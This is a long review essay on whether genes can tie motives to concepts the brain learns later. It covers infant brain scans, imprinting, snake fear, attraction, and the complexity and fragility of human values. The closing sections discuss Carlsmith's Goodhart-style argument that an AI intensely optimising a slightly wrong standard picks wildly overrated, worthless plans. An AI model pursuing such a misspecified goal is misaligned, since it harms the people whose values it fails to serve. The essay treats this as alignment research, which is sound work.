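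Byrnes replied that many areas of cortex first mix their inputs at random on a very small scale. If so, genes don't determine which cell will carry which signal, so they can't usefully set the connections that come next. The commenter doubted that this applies to the cortex, where neighbouring input cells respond to similar things and the connections to the next layer do not look random. This seems the best candidate for a counterexample, but whether it succeeds depends on how much of the preference for edges comes from retinal waves. Even if all of the preference is innate, an edge detector contains very little knowledge of the world.

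Innate categories would be a much more serious problem for Byrnes. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) looked for categories by scanning awake babies. They got usable data from 101 two-month-olds, 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults. Everyone saw 36 pictures, three each of 12 things such as cats, trees, shopping carts and rubber ducks. The researchers then compared the patterns of brain activity that different pictures produced.

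On the underside of the visual cortex, activity patterns for pictures of living things resembled each other more than they resembled the patterns for objects. After the researchers controlled for size, colour and simple aspects of shape, the correlation between these patterns and a perfect division into living things and objects was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Both the babies' and the adults' brains grouped the rubber duck with the animals. An area on the side of the visual cortex that distinguishes objects well in adults showed no categories at two or nine months.

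These categories appeared much earlier than studies of what babies look at had suggested. But the babies were 2.4 months old on average, so they had already had about three million waking seconds of visual experience, at Byrnes's rate of four million in three months. O'Doherty and colleagues also found that the babies' brain activity resembled that of a trained artificial network more than that of an untrained one, even when the network was trained on pictures without labels. The relevant features can therefore be learned just from visual experience. Few two-month-olds have seen a crab or a squirrel, which were among the pictures, but experience with other things may be enough, since the network of Xu and colleagues learned to distinguish faces from training that included no faces.

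O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether babies learn these categories very quickly or start with them. They suspect that experience is not the whole explanation, because babies of that age have blurred vision and see colour poorly. Scanning babies in their first days of life would test this better, though even that would not rule out learning from retinal waves.

### Firing sequences without experience

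Byrnes's standard example of a system that is useless until it learns is the hippocampus. Some neuroscientists think it contains ready-made patterns of activity. Its place cells each fire when a rat is in a particular place, so they fire in a particular order as the rat runs along a track. During rest afterwards, the same cells often fire in that order again, but much faster. Some researchers have reported "preplay", in which the cells fire during sleep in the order they will later follow on a track the rat has never seen.

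Rats in those experiments had grown up in ordinary cages, where they could have learned about straight lines from the walls. For *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics*, Farooq and Dragoi (2024) therefore raised five rats from birth inside translucent spheres 23 inches across and compared them with five from ordinary cages. At about 24 days old, each rat slept and then ran along a straight one-metre track for the first time.

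Both groups showed preplay of the track, although the rats from the spheres showed it less often. Once the rats were running, the researchers could use place cells to work out a rat's position to within about five centimetres in either group. The rats from the spheres were worse at distinguishing the two ends of the track, as if it were a loop, but four days of practice on straight tracks largely corrected this.

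Preplay is controversial. To rule out coincidence, researchers scramble their data and check how often the right order turns up by chance. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* (2026) found more preplay than expected by chance when it scrambled the order of moments in time, but not when it scrambled which neuron was which. The first test is generally considered less strict. A 2023 review, *Linking temporal coordination of hippocampal activity to memory function*, notes that another group has challenged the original finding. *Coordinated Emergence of Hippocampal Replay and Theta Sequences during Post-natal Development* (2019) reported that 17-day-old rats reactivate single places after exploring, but that sequences covering a whole path develop only gradually.

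Even if preplay is real, it would not much weaken Byrnes's argument. A stock of ready-made sequences could help a rat record a new route quickly, but it contains no information about where the food is.

Brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, have no eyes, ears or body, so they develop without experience of the outside world. Van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues reported in 2025 that neurons in human and mouse organoids fire in structured sequences, as they do in slices of cortex from newborn mice. Cortical neurons that the researchers had separated and grown in a flat layer did not fire in such sequences. In a preprint of the study, *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, an average of 28% of the neurons in eight human organoids fired in every burst of activity, in a consistent order.

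The experiment is good evidence that growing tissue organises its own activity without sensory input, but nobody has shown that the sequences represent anything or would help an animal. A random artificial network with feedback connections can also produce repeatable patterns before it has learned anything. The experiment therefore doesn't support the full headline of UC Santa Cruz's press release, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), which adds that the instructions are "for understanding the world".

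### How much depends on the answer

Byrnes would not be surprised by minor exceptions, such as a small group of cortical cells that runs some useful behaviour without learning it. His account of motives could accommodate a few, because it already includes innate detectors in the brainstem. Innate knowledge of people or danger across large areas of cortex would be a bigger problem for it, since he could no longer assume that the cortex must learn every useful thing it does.

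Turner's argument depends less on this question, because he thinks genes might be unable to refer to learned values even if part of the cortex is prewired. An innate edge detector would give genes something to connect to a reward, but people don't value edges. An innate category of living things would be more useful to evolution because genes could attach fear or affection to it directly, but they would still have no direct way to attach anything to debt or justice.

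The consistent location of learned categories may be a bigger problem for Turner than innate content. Arcaro and Livingstone report that young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed patches for them in consistent places. People who can read also have an area for text in a consistent place, although genes could not have evolved in advance to specify one. If experience reliably puts some concepts in the same part of the cortex, genes might be able to target them by location, even though the cortex started out with no information about them.

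## Whether genes can attach motives to concepts learned later

Genes might be able to specify some learned concepts by their location in the cortex. In the discussion of Turner's essay and in later work, people have suggested four other routes: innate examples, crude detectors that train better ones, sensations from inside the body, and the brain's guesses about what other people feel.

### Concepts that form in predictable places

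Turner considered whether concepts might form in predictable locations in the brain. Perhaps edge detectors always form in one area of the visual cortex, shape detectors in another, and the concept of a person at a reliable distance from both. A reader later defended a similar idea, arguing that genes determine where a sensation such as heat on the elbow arrives, and that if the distances between concepts are similar in everyone, a few such points would determine where the others form.

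Turner thought people born blind refute this. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so he expected their concept of a person to be in a very different place, where a circuit that checks the usual position would miss it. Yet blind people care about others as much as sighted people do. He concluded that the circuit either doesn't exist or isn't what makes people care.

He was right that blindness reorganises the visual cortex. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (Bedny and Saxe, 2012) reviews evidence that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to touch, sound and the grammar of spoken sentences. Magnetic pulses to this area cause blind people, but not sighted people, to make mistakes when they have to think of verbs. But the review also concludes that blindness leaves the brain areas for concepts largely unchanged,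 including concepts of objects, actions and mental states.

The most relevant brain areas are those people use to think about other minds. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, found that adults born blind use the same network as sighted adults, even when thinking about beliefs somebody formed by seeing. Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023), in *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, scanned 17 blind and 114 sighted children while they listened to stories. The same regions responded in both groups, though more weakly in the blind children, who also did slightly worse on questions about what characters believed and wanted. An earlier study that Richardson and colleagues cite found that sighted children reliably understood false beliefs at 5.1 years and blind children at 6.7.

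The result for faces is more surprising. Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020), in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, scanned people born blind while they felt 3D-printed objects. According to MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*, the 15 volunteers handled faces, hands, chairs and mazes. Touching faces produced a distinctive response in the usual face area, about as strong as in sighted people who did the task by touch. The researchers could also predict where the response would occur from how activity in the area correlated with activity elsewhere in the brain. A model trained on data from sighted people worked for blind people, and vice versa.

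Arcaro and Livingstone argue that face patches are located where they are because that part of the cortex favours curves and the centre of gaze. This explanation can't be complete, because blind people have no centre of gaze, and their face area responded no more to spheres and eggs than to cubes.

Other studies found the same location. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) found that different areas responded preferentially to different categories when 14 people born blind listened to sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (Arbel, Heimler and Amedi, 2022) and *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (Plaza, Renier and colleagues, 2023), blind people learned to recognise faces that a device had turned into sounds, and the same region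 responded preferentially to those faces.

But the area may do a different job in blind people. *Visual experience is necessary for dissociating face and language processing* (2024), a conference talk, reported that in 12 blind people this location responded more strongly to spoken language than to any other sound, including laughter. This was true even in the parts that responded to touched faces. *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses*, a preprint from the same year, tested 20 blind adults and found that responses to faces and language overlapped in the left hemisphere, whereas in sighted people they were separate. In blind people, a circuit that used activity there to detect faces would often respond to conversation instead. That mistake might be fairly harmless if the circuit only had to attach a motive to people in general.

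Turner's argument from blindness therefore fails as he stated it, because the brain areas that blind people use to think about others are in roughly the usual places. That doesn't show that genes use those locations. MIT News wrote of the 2009 study that the layout might come from genes or from nonvisual experience, such as language.

The locations are also very coarse. The smallest patch that an ordinary brain scan distinguishes contains perhaps a million neurons. Singling out one neuron in the cortex takes about 34 bits, and knowing the right patch would supply about 14 of them (log₂(16 billion / 1 million)), leaving 20 to find. A fixed wire to one neuron would therefore be useless. A circuit that learns could connect to the whole patch and strengthen whichever connections proved useful, but it would need a signal to learn from.

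### Innate examples

One commenter on Turner's essay proposed that genes could specify a concept with examples. In his deliberately silly version, the genome contains a few pictures of trees. Once the cortex has learned about the world, the brain runs the pictures through it and picks the neuron that responds most strongly.

A few examples could narrow the search greatly. If one cortical neuron in 1,000 responds strongly to any given picture, and the responses are independent, one picture leaves 16 million candidates, two leave 16,000, three leave 16, and four leave 0.016. A neuron that responds to all four is thus unlikely to do so by chance. At 1,000 bits per picture, ten pictures would need little more than a kilobyte.

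Real neurons' responses are not independent, though. Many neurons might respond to all four pictures because each picture shows green on top of brown. The method would find whatever the examples have in common, which may not be the concept of a tree, and it would be unreliable in cases unlike the examples.

The commenter thought that genes could specify even death this way, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. Turner replied that genes can't locate most of these concepts either, and Pope added that ideas of death differ too much between cultures. The commenter answered that the details don't matter, because somebody who believes in ghosts still knows that a dead lion can't kill her, and a rough match would pick out her concept of death as well as anyone else's.

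That is a good answer to Pope, but Turner's objection is harder to answer, and no biologist has found anything in the brain that could do the search. Retinal waves before birth show that genes can produce activity that resembles sensory input, but they are far too simple to depict a tree. It would be easier to wait until the child sees a real tree and have an innate detector signal that it is there.

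### Crude detectors that train better ones

Jacob Cannell proposed something close to this in reply to Turner, which he called "proxy matching". An innate circuit detects something simple that usually accompanies the important thing early in life. While it is active, it trains a learned circuit in the newer parts of the brain, and the learned circuit gradually takes over. The innate circuit only needs to distinguish its target from whatever else a young animal is likely to meet.

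Cannell's main example is filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick, duckling or gosling becomes attached to a moving object and follows it. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can be a person or a box. Eckhard Hess found in the 1950s that mallard ducklings imprinted best between 13 and 16 hours after hatching.

Byrnes has sketched how this could work in his model of the brain, while admitting that he knows little about geese. One Thought Assessor, a circuit that learns to predict innate reactions, is reserved for the mother. During the sensitive period, a crude detector in the bird's brainstem tells it when a mother-like object is in view. The assessor adjusts its connections to the neurons that are active at that moment, and then stops learning for good. In simplified form, the rule is

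Δw = η g (d − y) x

where w is the strength of a connection to the assessor, x is the activity of the neuron at the other end, and y is the assessor's output. The detector's signal d is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and η is the learning rate. The gate g is 1 during the sensitive period and 0 afterwards.

The learned circuit can become more accurate than the detector that trained it. Suppose the detector fires 60% of the time when the hen is in view and 5% of the time when something else is. With training, the circuit's output approaches 0.6 for the hen and 0.05 for other things. If the chick follows anything that scores above 0.3, it will follow the hen every time, even though the detector misses her 40% of the time. Training averages out random errors but not systematic ones, so if a researcher's boots are the only large moving things in view, the chick will learn to follow boots.

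Experiments on chicks have found both parts of this mechanism. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis hatched chicks in the dark and trained them on either a red box or a stuffed hen. The chicks came to prefer what they had seen, but all groups, including those trained on the box, liked the hen more a day after training than two hours after. The innate preference was crude, since chicks with no visual experience responded mainly to the head and neck, and a stuffed duck or polecat attracted them as much as a hen did. Giorgio Vallortigara and his colleagues showed in 2005 that chicks with no visual experience also prefer dots that move like a walking animal, even when the animal is a cat.

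In earlier work, Horn and Brian McCabe destroyed a small region on both sides of the forebrain in chicks. Chicks that had trained on a red box lost most of their preference for it. Chicks that had trained on the stuffed hen were much less affected, presumably because the innate preference doesn't depend on that region. This is strong evidence that the innate and learned preferences use different circuits.

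What the chick learns is also much richer than the detector. Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees on a screen. He reported in 2013 that they could recognise it from angles they had never seen.

A reader of Byrnes's account pointed out that a mother's look, sound and smell change over time, so an assessor that stopped learning would become out of date. Byrnes suggested that the assessor might keep learning whenever it was already 95% confident, but worried that it could then drift until it responded to noise. He also suggested that an older goose may switch to a different attachment, based on familiarity.

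Turner's more basic objection was that the scheme seemed implausible whenever he tried to think of a detector for something like "this person is cheating me". He never considered imprinting inaccessible to genes, because it starts from things that eyes and ears can detect. Cannell's closest attempt at an answer was jealousy. Innate cues first attach attraction to a particular person, and other cues, such as smiles, gaze and tone of voice, then indicate that this person is attracted to somebody else. This account is plausible, but each step requires a detector that nobody has found.

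### Sensations from inside the body

Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, thought Turner had started from the wrong picture of evolution. Long before any animal had a cortex, genes were building systems that regulated feeding, temperature, reproduction and responses to danger. Even organisms without neurons find food and avoid harm. When the cortex evolved, it could connect to these systems, so it did not have to learn everything from raw sights and sounds.

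Kulveit thinks genes attach motives to learned concepts mainly through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex learns to predict its inputs, which include hunger, a racing heart and the effects of hormones, so its concepts become linked to bodily states as it learns them. In his terms, genes might fix the brain's expectation about one internal variable at "not hungry", and the brain would then come to care about anything in the world that keeps this true.

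Kulveit later reviewed Turner's essay and called it influential but confused. He invited readers to imagine a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and notice the bodily fear that follows. Turner asked what evidence shows that the older systems give genes access to abstract concepts, and couldn't see how those systems make love of family easier to explain.

Kulveit's example shows that a concept can trigger bodily fear in an adult, which Turner never denied, but not whether genes created that link. Most people who fear an armed stranger have never been attacked by one, so something else must have connected the idea with the fear, perhaps pain from sharp objects or other people's alarm.

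An experiment on rats provides better evidence. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that flashed and clicked when they licked it. Rats that were then made ill later avoided the sweet taste, but not the light and noise. Rats that received electric shocks did the reverse. Many laboratories have since confirmed that animals readily link nausea with taste. The rat's brain therefore restricts which perceptions a bodily signal can attach to, and this restriction is probably innate. But the senses detect a taste directly, and nobody has done a comparable experiment for an idea like justice.

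If bodily states help attach motives to concepts, people should sometimes attach a motive to the wrong thing. In 1974 Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron had a woman interview men on a high, swaying footbridge and on a low, solid one. Of the men who took her phone number, 9 of 18 from the high bridge called her, compared with 2 of 16 from the low one. The men had chosen which bridge to cross, so the groups may have already differed. A 1998 meta-analysis of 33 experiments confirmed that physical arousal affects attraction, but found that it does so even when people know why their hearts are racing, so confusion about the cause can't be the full explanation.

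### Other people's feelings

Byrnes has worked on the hardest cases, the social instincts, since 2019. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a comment about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. He will feel stung. No gene can contain information about Rita or politics, yet some innate circuit must receive a signal that this is an occasion for feeling stung.

One of his simpler sketches concerns small children's fear of strangers. In it, an innate detector in the brainstem responds to the sight, sound or smell of an adult and triggers fear by default. But if the child's Thought Assessors predict comfort and safety, because this adult has been kind before, the brainstem follows that prediction and the fear stops. The innate circuit doesn't have to identify the adult because it responds to the cortex's prediction.

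Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) extends this to other people's feelings. The account has four parts:

- Innate detectors for faces, voices and the like switch on a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that means roughly "I am thinking of another person".
- Thought Assessors learn to predict this signal, so that merely thinking of Rita can trigger it.
- The brainstem can direct attention and turn learning on or off, which influences what each assessor learns.
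- When the signal comes on, the cortex briefly stops attending to the state of its own body. Any feeling it represents at that moment is probably Rita's, and the innate circuits can treat it that way.

The last step uses assessors that have learned from a person's own feelings, for example which activity in the cortex goes with being in pain. Thinking about someone else's pain activates some of the same neurons, so the assessors respond weakly to that too. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, and it lasts a fraction of a second.

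Learning has to be off at that moment, or the response would disappear, because somebody who watches another person being hit isn't hit himself, so his prediction of pain is wrong every time. If the prediction starts at 0.3 and each error reduces it by a tenth, it falls below 0.04 after 20 occasions. For a related reason, *Against empathy-by-default*, another of Byrnes's posts, rejects Beren Millidge's 2023 argument that empathy is a natural by-product of learning. Byrnes points out that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta.

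An innate circuit could then turn other people's feelings into motives. Byrnes proposes that it also uses a signal for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and one for how much is at stake. A rough formula for the resulting reward is

R = a × f × p

where p is how pleased the other person seems, f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and a is the observer's own level of arousal. If a friend (f = 0.8) is fairly pleased (p = 0.5) and a is 1, the reward is 0.4. An enemy's equal pleasure gives −0.4 and an enemy's displeasure gives 0.4, which is spite. With a boss, who matters more, a might be 2 and the reward would double.

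The same circuit could explain why people want others to like them. It responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact with a person or says hello, and at such moments that somebody is usually thinking about the person. People therefore learn to want others to be pleased with them, although no innate circuit represents the idea of being liked. *Social drives 1* and its sequel, both from November 2025, call the two effects Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and apply them to everyday behaviour such as dehumanisation, seeking status and enforcing norms. One reader objected that approval can keep people enforcing a norm but can't explain how they started. Another pointed out that soldiers sometimes feel real compassion for a wounded enemy, which is hard to explain if a single friend-or-enemy signal determines the response.

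Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the assessors, fairly confident about attention and empathetic simulation, and calls the particular instincts speculative. Some of his evidence comes from rats, which will free a trapped stranger if they feel friendly towards it. In the 2014 experiments he cites, albino rats that had lived since birth with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not strangers of their own. Helping therefore depends on whom a rat has learned to treat as familiar. But Byrnes accepts that rats might help without simulating anyone's feelings, for instance if they find the sound of a happy squeak rewarding.

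His theory also predicts that innate circuits can respond to what somebody seems to feel, because they already process pain, arousal and pleasure, but can't respond directly to what somebody sees or believes. For example, if Rita is looking at a saxophone, the hypothalamus can't use that information.

### Fear of snakes

Snakes are a good test of crude detectors because they have a distinctive shape and have threatened primates for a very long time. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka and her colleagues found that rhesus monkeys from the wild were terrified of snakes, while most monkeys born in the laboratory were not. When young laboratory monkeys watched their wild-born parents react to a snake, five of six quickly developed a lasting fear of snakes.

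Michael Cook and Mineka then edited videos so that a frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to different objects. Monkeys that watched the videos became afraid of toy snakes and toy crocodiles, but not of flowers or a toy rabbit. So the monkeys had no innate fear of snakes, but they had something that made this fear much easier to learn. The result is influential, but the groups were small and came from one research programme.

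Studies of people have found something similar. Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache reported in 2008 that three-year-olds, like adults, find a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes. Several other laboratories have replicated this. LoBue later found that people also detect simple curved lines faster than straight ones, which suggests that the snake detector responds to a shape as simple as a coil. That would explain why a garden hose also triggers it. Babies don't appear to be afraid of snakes, but they look longer at films of snakes when they hear a frightened voice.

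Fredrik Åhs and his colleagues reviewed the experiments in 2018 and found little support for another claim psychologists had long believed, that fear of snakes or spiders learned in the laboratory lasts longer than learned fear of other things.

In 2013 Quan Van Le and colleagues may have found a snake detector in the brain. They recorded from the pulvinar, a structure below the cortex that receives signals from the superior colliculus, in two macaques that had grown up without seeing snakes. Of the 91 neurons that responded to the pictures the monkeys were shown, about 40% responded most strongly to snakes. The result needs replication because it comes from only two animals, but the evidence as a whole fits well with Cannell's proposal that a crude detector directs attention and experience supplies the fear.

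### Childhood companions

In 1891 the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live together as small children find each other sexually unattractive as adults. Genes can't specify the concept of a sister, but they could make attraction depend on early familiarity. Byrnes suggests that the effect might work much like imprinting, but with the opposite result. It should then wrongly produce sexual indifference between unrelated children who grow up together, and fail to produce it between siblings who grow up apart.

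Israeli kibbutzim once raised unrelated children together in small groups. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people from kibbutzim and reported in 1971 that only 14 were between members of the same group, and that none of those couples had been together continuously for their first six years. But children from the same group might avoid marrying each other for other reasons, such as their friends' opinions. In a 2009 paper, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai reported interviews with 60 people who had grown up this way. Many remembered being attracted to someone in their group, and few described anything like aversion. These interviews considerably weaken the most famous evidence for the effect.

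Arthur Wolf's evidence from Taiwan is stronger. Some families there used to adopt a baby girl and later marry her to their son. Wolf studied more than 14,000 marriages and found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults, especially if the girl had arrived before she was three. Justine McCabe found a similar pattern in a Lebanese village in 1983. Cousins who had grown up in close contact had 23% fewer children in their first 25 years of marriage than other couples, and were four times as likely to divorce. Resentment of an arranged match could explain some of the Taiwanese result, but it doesn't easily explain why the girl's age on arrival mattered so much.

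Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides found a second possible cue in a 2007 study of about 600 people. Those who had seen their mother caring for a baby sibling were more disgusted by the thought of incest with that sibling, however long they had lived together. Without this cue, disgust varied with how long they had lived together. The study used questionnaires, so people may partly have reported what they thought they ought to feel.

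The Westermarck effect is probably real but weaker than textbooks used to suggest. It reduces attraction on average but doesn't reliably produce aversion. That is still a specific influence on a motive concerning siblings, and it doesn't require genes to locate the concept of a sibling.

### Sexual attraction

Sexual attraction appears years after birth and is usually directed at a learned category, such as women or men. Cannell thinks innate detectors for faces, body shape, symmetry and other cues attach it to the right concept. Pope thinks attraction mostly comes from changes in the reward system as the body matures, perhaps with some innate biases in attention.

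In some animals, early learning has a large effect on mate preference. Keith Kendrick and his colleagues had goats raise newborn lambs and sheep raise newborn kids. They reported in 1998 that the adult males preferred females of their foster mother's species, and still did after three years with their own species. The females' preferences were weaker and reversed within a year or two. Evidently the males' genes did not specify which species to prefer, and the males learned this when young.

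People don't seem to learn which sex attracts them from how others treat them. J. Michael Bailey and colleagues reviewed seven cases in which doctors had surgically reassigned baby boys as girls, after accidents or malformations, and their families had raised them as girls. In all seven, the person later reported attraction mainly to women. Seven is a small number, but upbringing should have pushed them toward men. So something before birth probably influences which sex a man is attracted to. It could do so by making certain shapes, smells or voices rewarding, without any innate concept of a woman.

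The cues can't all be visual, since blind people also experience attraction. Johan Karremans and colleagues asked 19 men blind from birth to feel two mannequins. The men preferred the one with the narrower waist relative to its hips, though less strongly than sighted men did. The blind men might have learned this preference from other people's remarks, so the study doesn't prove that it is innate.

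If crude cues attach attraction to people, errors in attraction should also follow a pattern. Claudia Scorolli and colleagues examined 381 online fetish groups in 2007, with at least 5,000 members in total. About 33% of the preferences they counted were for parts or features of the body, 30% were for things people wear, and only 5% were for objects unrelated to the body. Feet and shoes were the most common targets. Attraction seems to spread from people to the things that usually accompany them, as one would expect if it begins with rough cues and is then shaped by learning. Attraction to pictures of people is a more common error of the same kind, because a flat image can trigger the cues when no person is there.

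Attempts to create a fetish in the laboratory have been less convincing. In the 1960s Stanley Rachman showed a few men slides of boots followed by pictures of naked women, until the boots alone aroused them. Later experiments have mostly found weak effects that soon fade. Simple association therefore doesn't explain why some fetishes last a lifetime. Fetishes may form during a sensitive period that adult volunteers have already passed.

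### Whether these mechanisms refute Turner

Turner denied that genes can build a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about a particular learned concept. None of these mechanisms does that on its own. The chick's detector responds to a head and neck, and the learned circuit picks out a mother only if a hen is in the right place. Pope accepted imprinting from the start and thought that genes have various ways to target concepts close to the senses. The mechanisms are therefore the indirect routes that Turner and Pope allowed, and they don't refute Turner's claim as he defined it.

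They do make the word "inaccessible" misleading. In Byrnes's model, genes fix where an assessor's output goes and what trains it. Once the assessor has learned, it sends a signal that means "mother" to a circuit in the hypothalamus, at a location that was the same in every chick before it hatched. For natural selection, this is nearly as good as having found the concept in the cortex. Engineers could try to copy this by training a separate output on crude but reliable signals while an AI is still learning. One commenter told Turner that genes probably have a copyable method for some concepts while most others remain out of reach, and the evidence from imprinting and snakes supports this.

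Genes seem able to attach a motive to a concept learned later only if the concept has an early signal that a newborn's brain can already detect, whether in the outside world, in the body or in other people's apparent feelings. On Turner's list, family has several such signals, and status has plausible ones. Death is a harder case. A child may experience pain, loud noises and frightened adults long before she encounters death, but it is unclear whether these would attach fear to the concept of death or only to its usual causes. Nobody has suggested a signal for sunk costs or for learning that animals are made of cells.

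## Whether learned values are less complex or less fragile

If genes supply only crude early signals and experience supplies the concepts, evolution contributes a fairly short part of what an adult values. That does not by itself show that human values are simpler than Yudkowsky thought. Whether they are less fragile is a separate question, because complexity is the length of a description and fragility is the damage that an error in it would do, and learning affects the two differently. Human values might seem less fragile because billions of people grow up with different genes in different homes and still mostly love their children.

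### How long a description has to be

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of some data x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. For example, the Swedish translation of a novel is complex, but much less complex given the original.

Let V be everything a particular adult values, G her genome and E everything she has experienced, including in the womb. If chance played no part in her development, V would follow from G and E. A program could contain both, simulate her growing up, and print the result. Therefore

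K(V) ≤ K(G) + K(E) + c

where c is the length of the simulator, which has to include a good deal of chemistry but is the same for everyone. A description of her values never needs to be longer than descriptions of her genome and her experience put together.

The genome holds less than a gigabyte, but a person takes in far more information through experience. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about ten million bits a second. Over twenty years of waking life, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than half a million times what the genome can hold. Most of this input is repetitive, so K(E) is far smaller than the total, but it could still be much larger than K(G). A small genome therefore doesn't imply that human values are simple.

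The result changes if the experience is already available:

K(V | E) ≤ K(G) + c

Someone with a full record of a person's experience would need at most a genome's worth of further information, plus a simulator, to work out that person's values. They would probably need much less than a full genome, since most of it has nothing to do with motives.

For example, suppose a child hears 1,000 tunes, each a random sequence of 100 notes from a scale of eight. Her genes make her love any tune that ends on the note it began with, so she will love about 125 of them. Writing down one of these takes 297 bits (three for each note except the last, which copies the first), so the list of tunes she loves takes about 37,000 bits. The genetic rule might take 200 bits. Someone describing her taste from nothing would have to write out the tunes, because random notes don't compress, while someone who already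 had recordings of everything she had heard would need only the rule.

Both formulas give maximums, so they don't show that adult values are complex. If the child had ended up liking all music equally, a few words would describe her taste.

Real development also involves chance, which adds a term to both formulas. Suppose the child's brain in effect tosses a coin for each of the 125 tunes, and she loves only those that come up heads. Someone with the recordings would now need up to 325 bits instead of 200, and would have to ask her for the extra 125, because they are in neither her genes nor her experience. Chance may matter a lot for individuals, since identical twins who grow up together often have quite different personalities. It matters less for a description of what people in general value, because such a description can leave out each person's accidents.

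In his reply to Geoffrey Miller, Byrnes guessed that the innate drives would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and that everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. His own examples of likes are a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and he says he could add 5,000 more. At 60 characters a line, a million lines would take 60 megabytes, which the genome could in principle hold. A billion lines would take 60 gigabytes, nearly 80 times what the genome could hold. Nobody has measured either length, but even his lower figure would make the description of an adult's likes a few hundred times longer than that of the drives.

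An AI that had to know what people value could start from what they have written. In one way, this is better than a record of their experience, because it includes their own accounts of what they want. In the example of the tunes, it would be like having the child's diary as well as the recordings, and a reader could use them to work out her rule without looking at her genes.

Yudkowsky's side of the debate had allowed for something like this. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes a passage from Arbital, an alignment reference site that Yudkowsky helped found. According to the passage, a rule that would arrive at human values after taking in all the available evidence could plausibly be much shorter than a description of the values themselves, though by 2017 nobody had proposed a formal rule of this kind that survived criticism. Learning therefore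 leaves human values about as complex as Yudkowsky said, but it gives some reason to hope that a well-informed machine would lack only a small part of their description.

### Complexity after reflection

So far V has meant what an adult wants now, which may differ from what she would want after thinking it over. In 2011 Wei Dai started a discussion on LessWrong about whether the godshatter argument applies to those reflective values.

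Dai thought that what he really wanted might be simpler than his everyday behaviour. Some of the complexity in a person's brain, such as the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome or exactly how easily someone becomes addicted to gambling, doesn't matter to what that person values. Yudkowsky would need a further argument to show that much of the remaining complexity matters, even to people who would gladly discard it.

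Another participant answered that only a tiny fraction of possible values are simple. Brains hold a great deal of data, so expecting all of it to fit in a short summary is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. A third objected that some things, including much of mathematics, tend to be simple, and that someone would have to show that minds are not among them.

The discussion also covered an AI that only has to make a cheeseburger, without killing the neighbour's dog for meat. Such an AI seems to need to know a lot about people, but Dai suggested that it might not if its goal counted anything consequential that crossed a certain boundary as bad, unless it was a cheeseburger. He added that failing to think of a simple goal for a task is only weak evidence that none exists, because there are so many simple goals to search through.

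Dai seems right that the godshatter argument does not settle whether reflective values are complex. Evolution may have given people many separate desires, but a person can reflect on them and decide that only pleasure matters. That value is short to state, but a full description would have to define pleasure. She might instead decide that everyone should get what they want, but that description is short only if the reader can find out what people want. Dai thought that defenders of complex values might have to retreat to the weaker claim that people who believe in simple values have plans that would turn out badly by the defenders' own standards, which is a claim about fragility.

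### What the fragility argument needs

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives a more exact version of the thesis. He considers two agents whose values differ slightly after reflection. Value is fragile if a future that one of them has optimised very intensely would be worth little to the other. He separates this from the claim that small psychological differences lead to different values after reflection. Two people who start out different might converge on reflection, in which case fragility would do no harm between them. Or they might never quite agree, but each might still be delighted with the other's ideal future.

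The main theoretical argument for fragility is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. Suppose every plan has a true worth between 0 and 10, and an AI picks the plan that rates highest by a slightly wrong standard. The standard is off by less than a point for nearly all plans, but it overrates one in 100,000 by 100 to 1,000 points. If the AI considers 100 plans, the chance that one is wildly overrated is only 0.1%, and it will usually pick a plan worth 9 or more. If it considers a million, about ten will be wildly overrated, and it will pick one of those. That plan's true worth will be about 5 on average, the same as for a plan picked at random. If a random plan is worth nothing, as a random arrangement of matter would be, the AI's pick will probably be worth nothing too.

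The example depends on the rare, huge errors. If the AI's error never exceeded one point, considering a million plans would do no harm. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith similarly complains that people who argue that values are fragile need to say much more about when and why the two standards diverge. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who observes that Yudkowsky's examples, such as a mind that lacks only boredom, are rather special kinds of slight difference.

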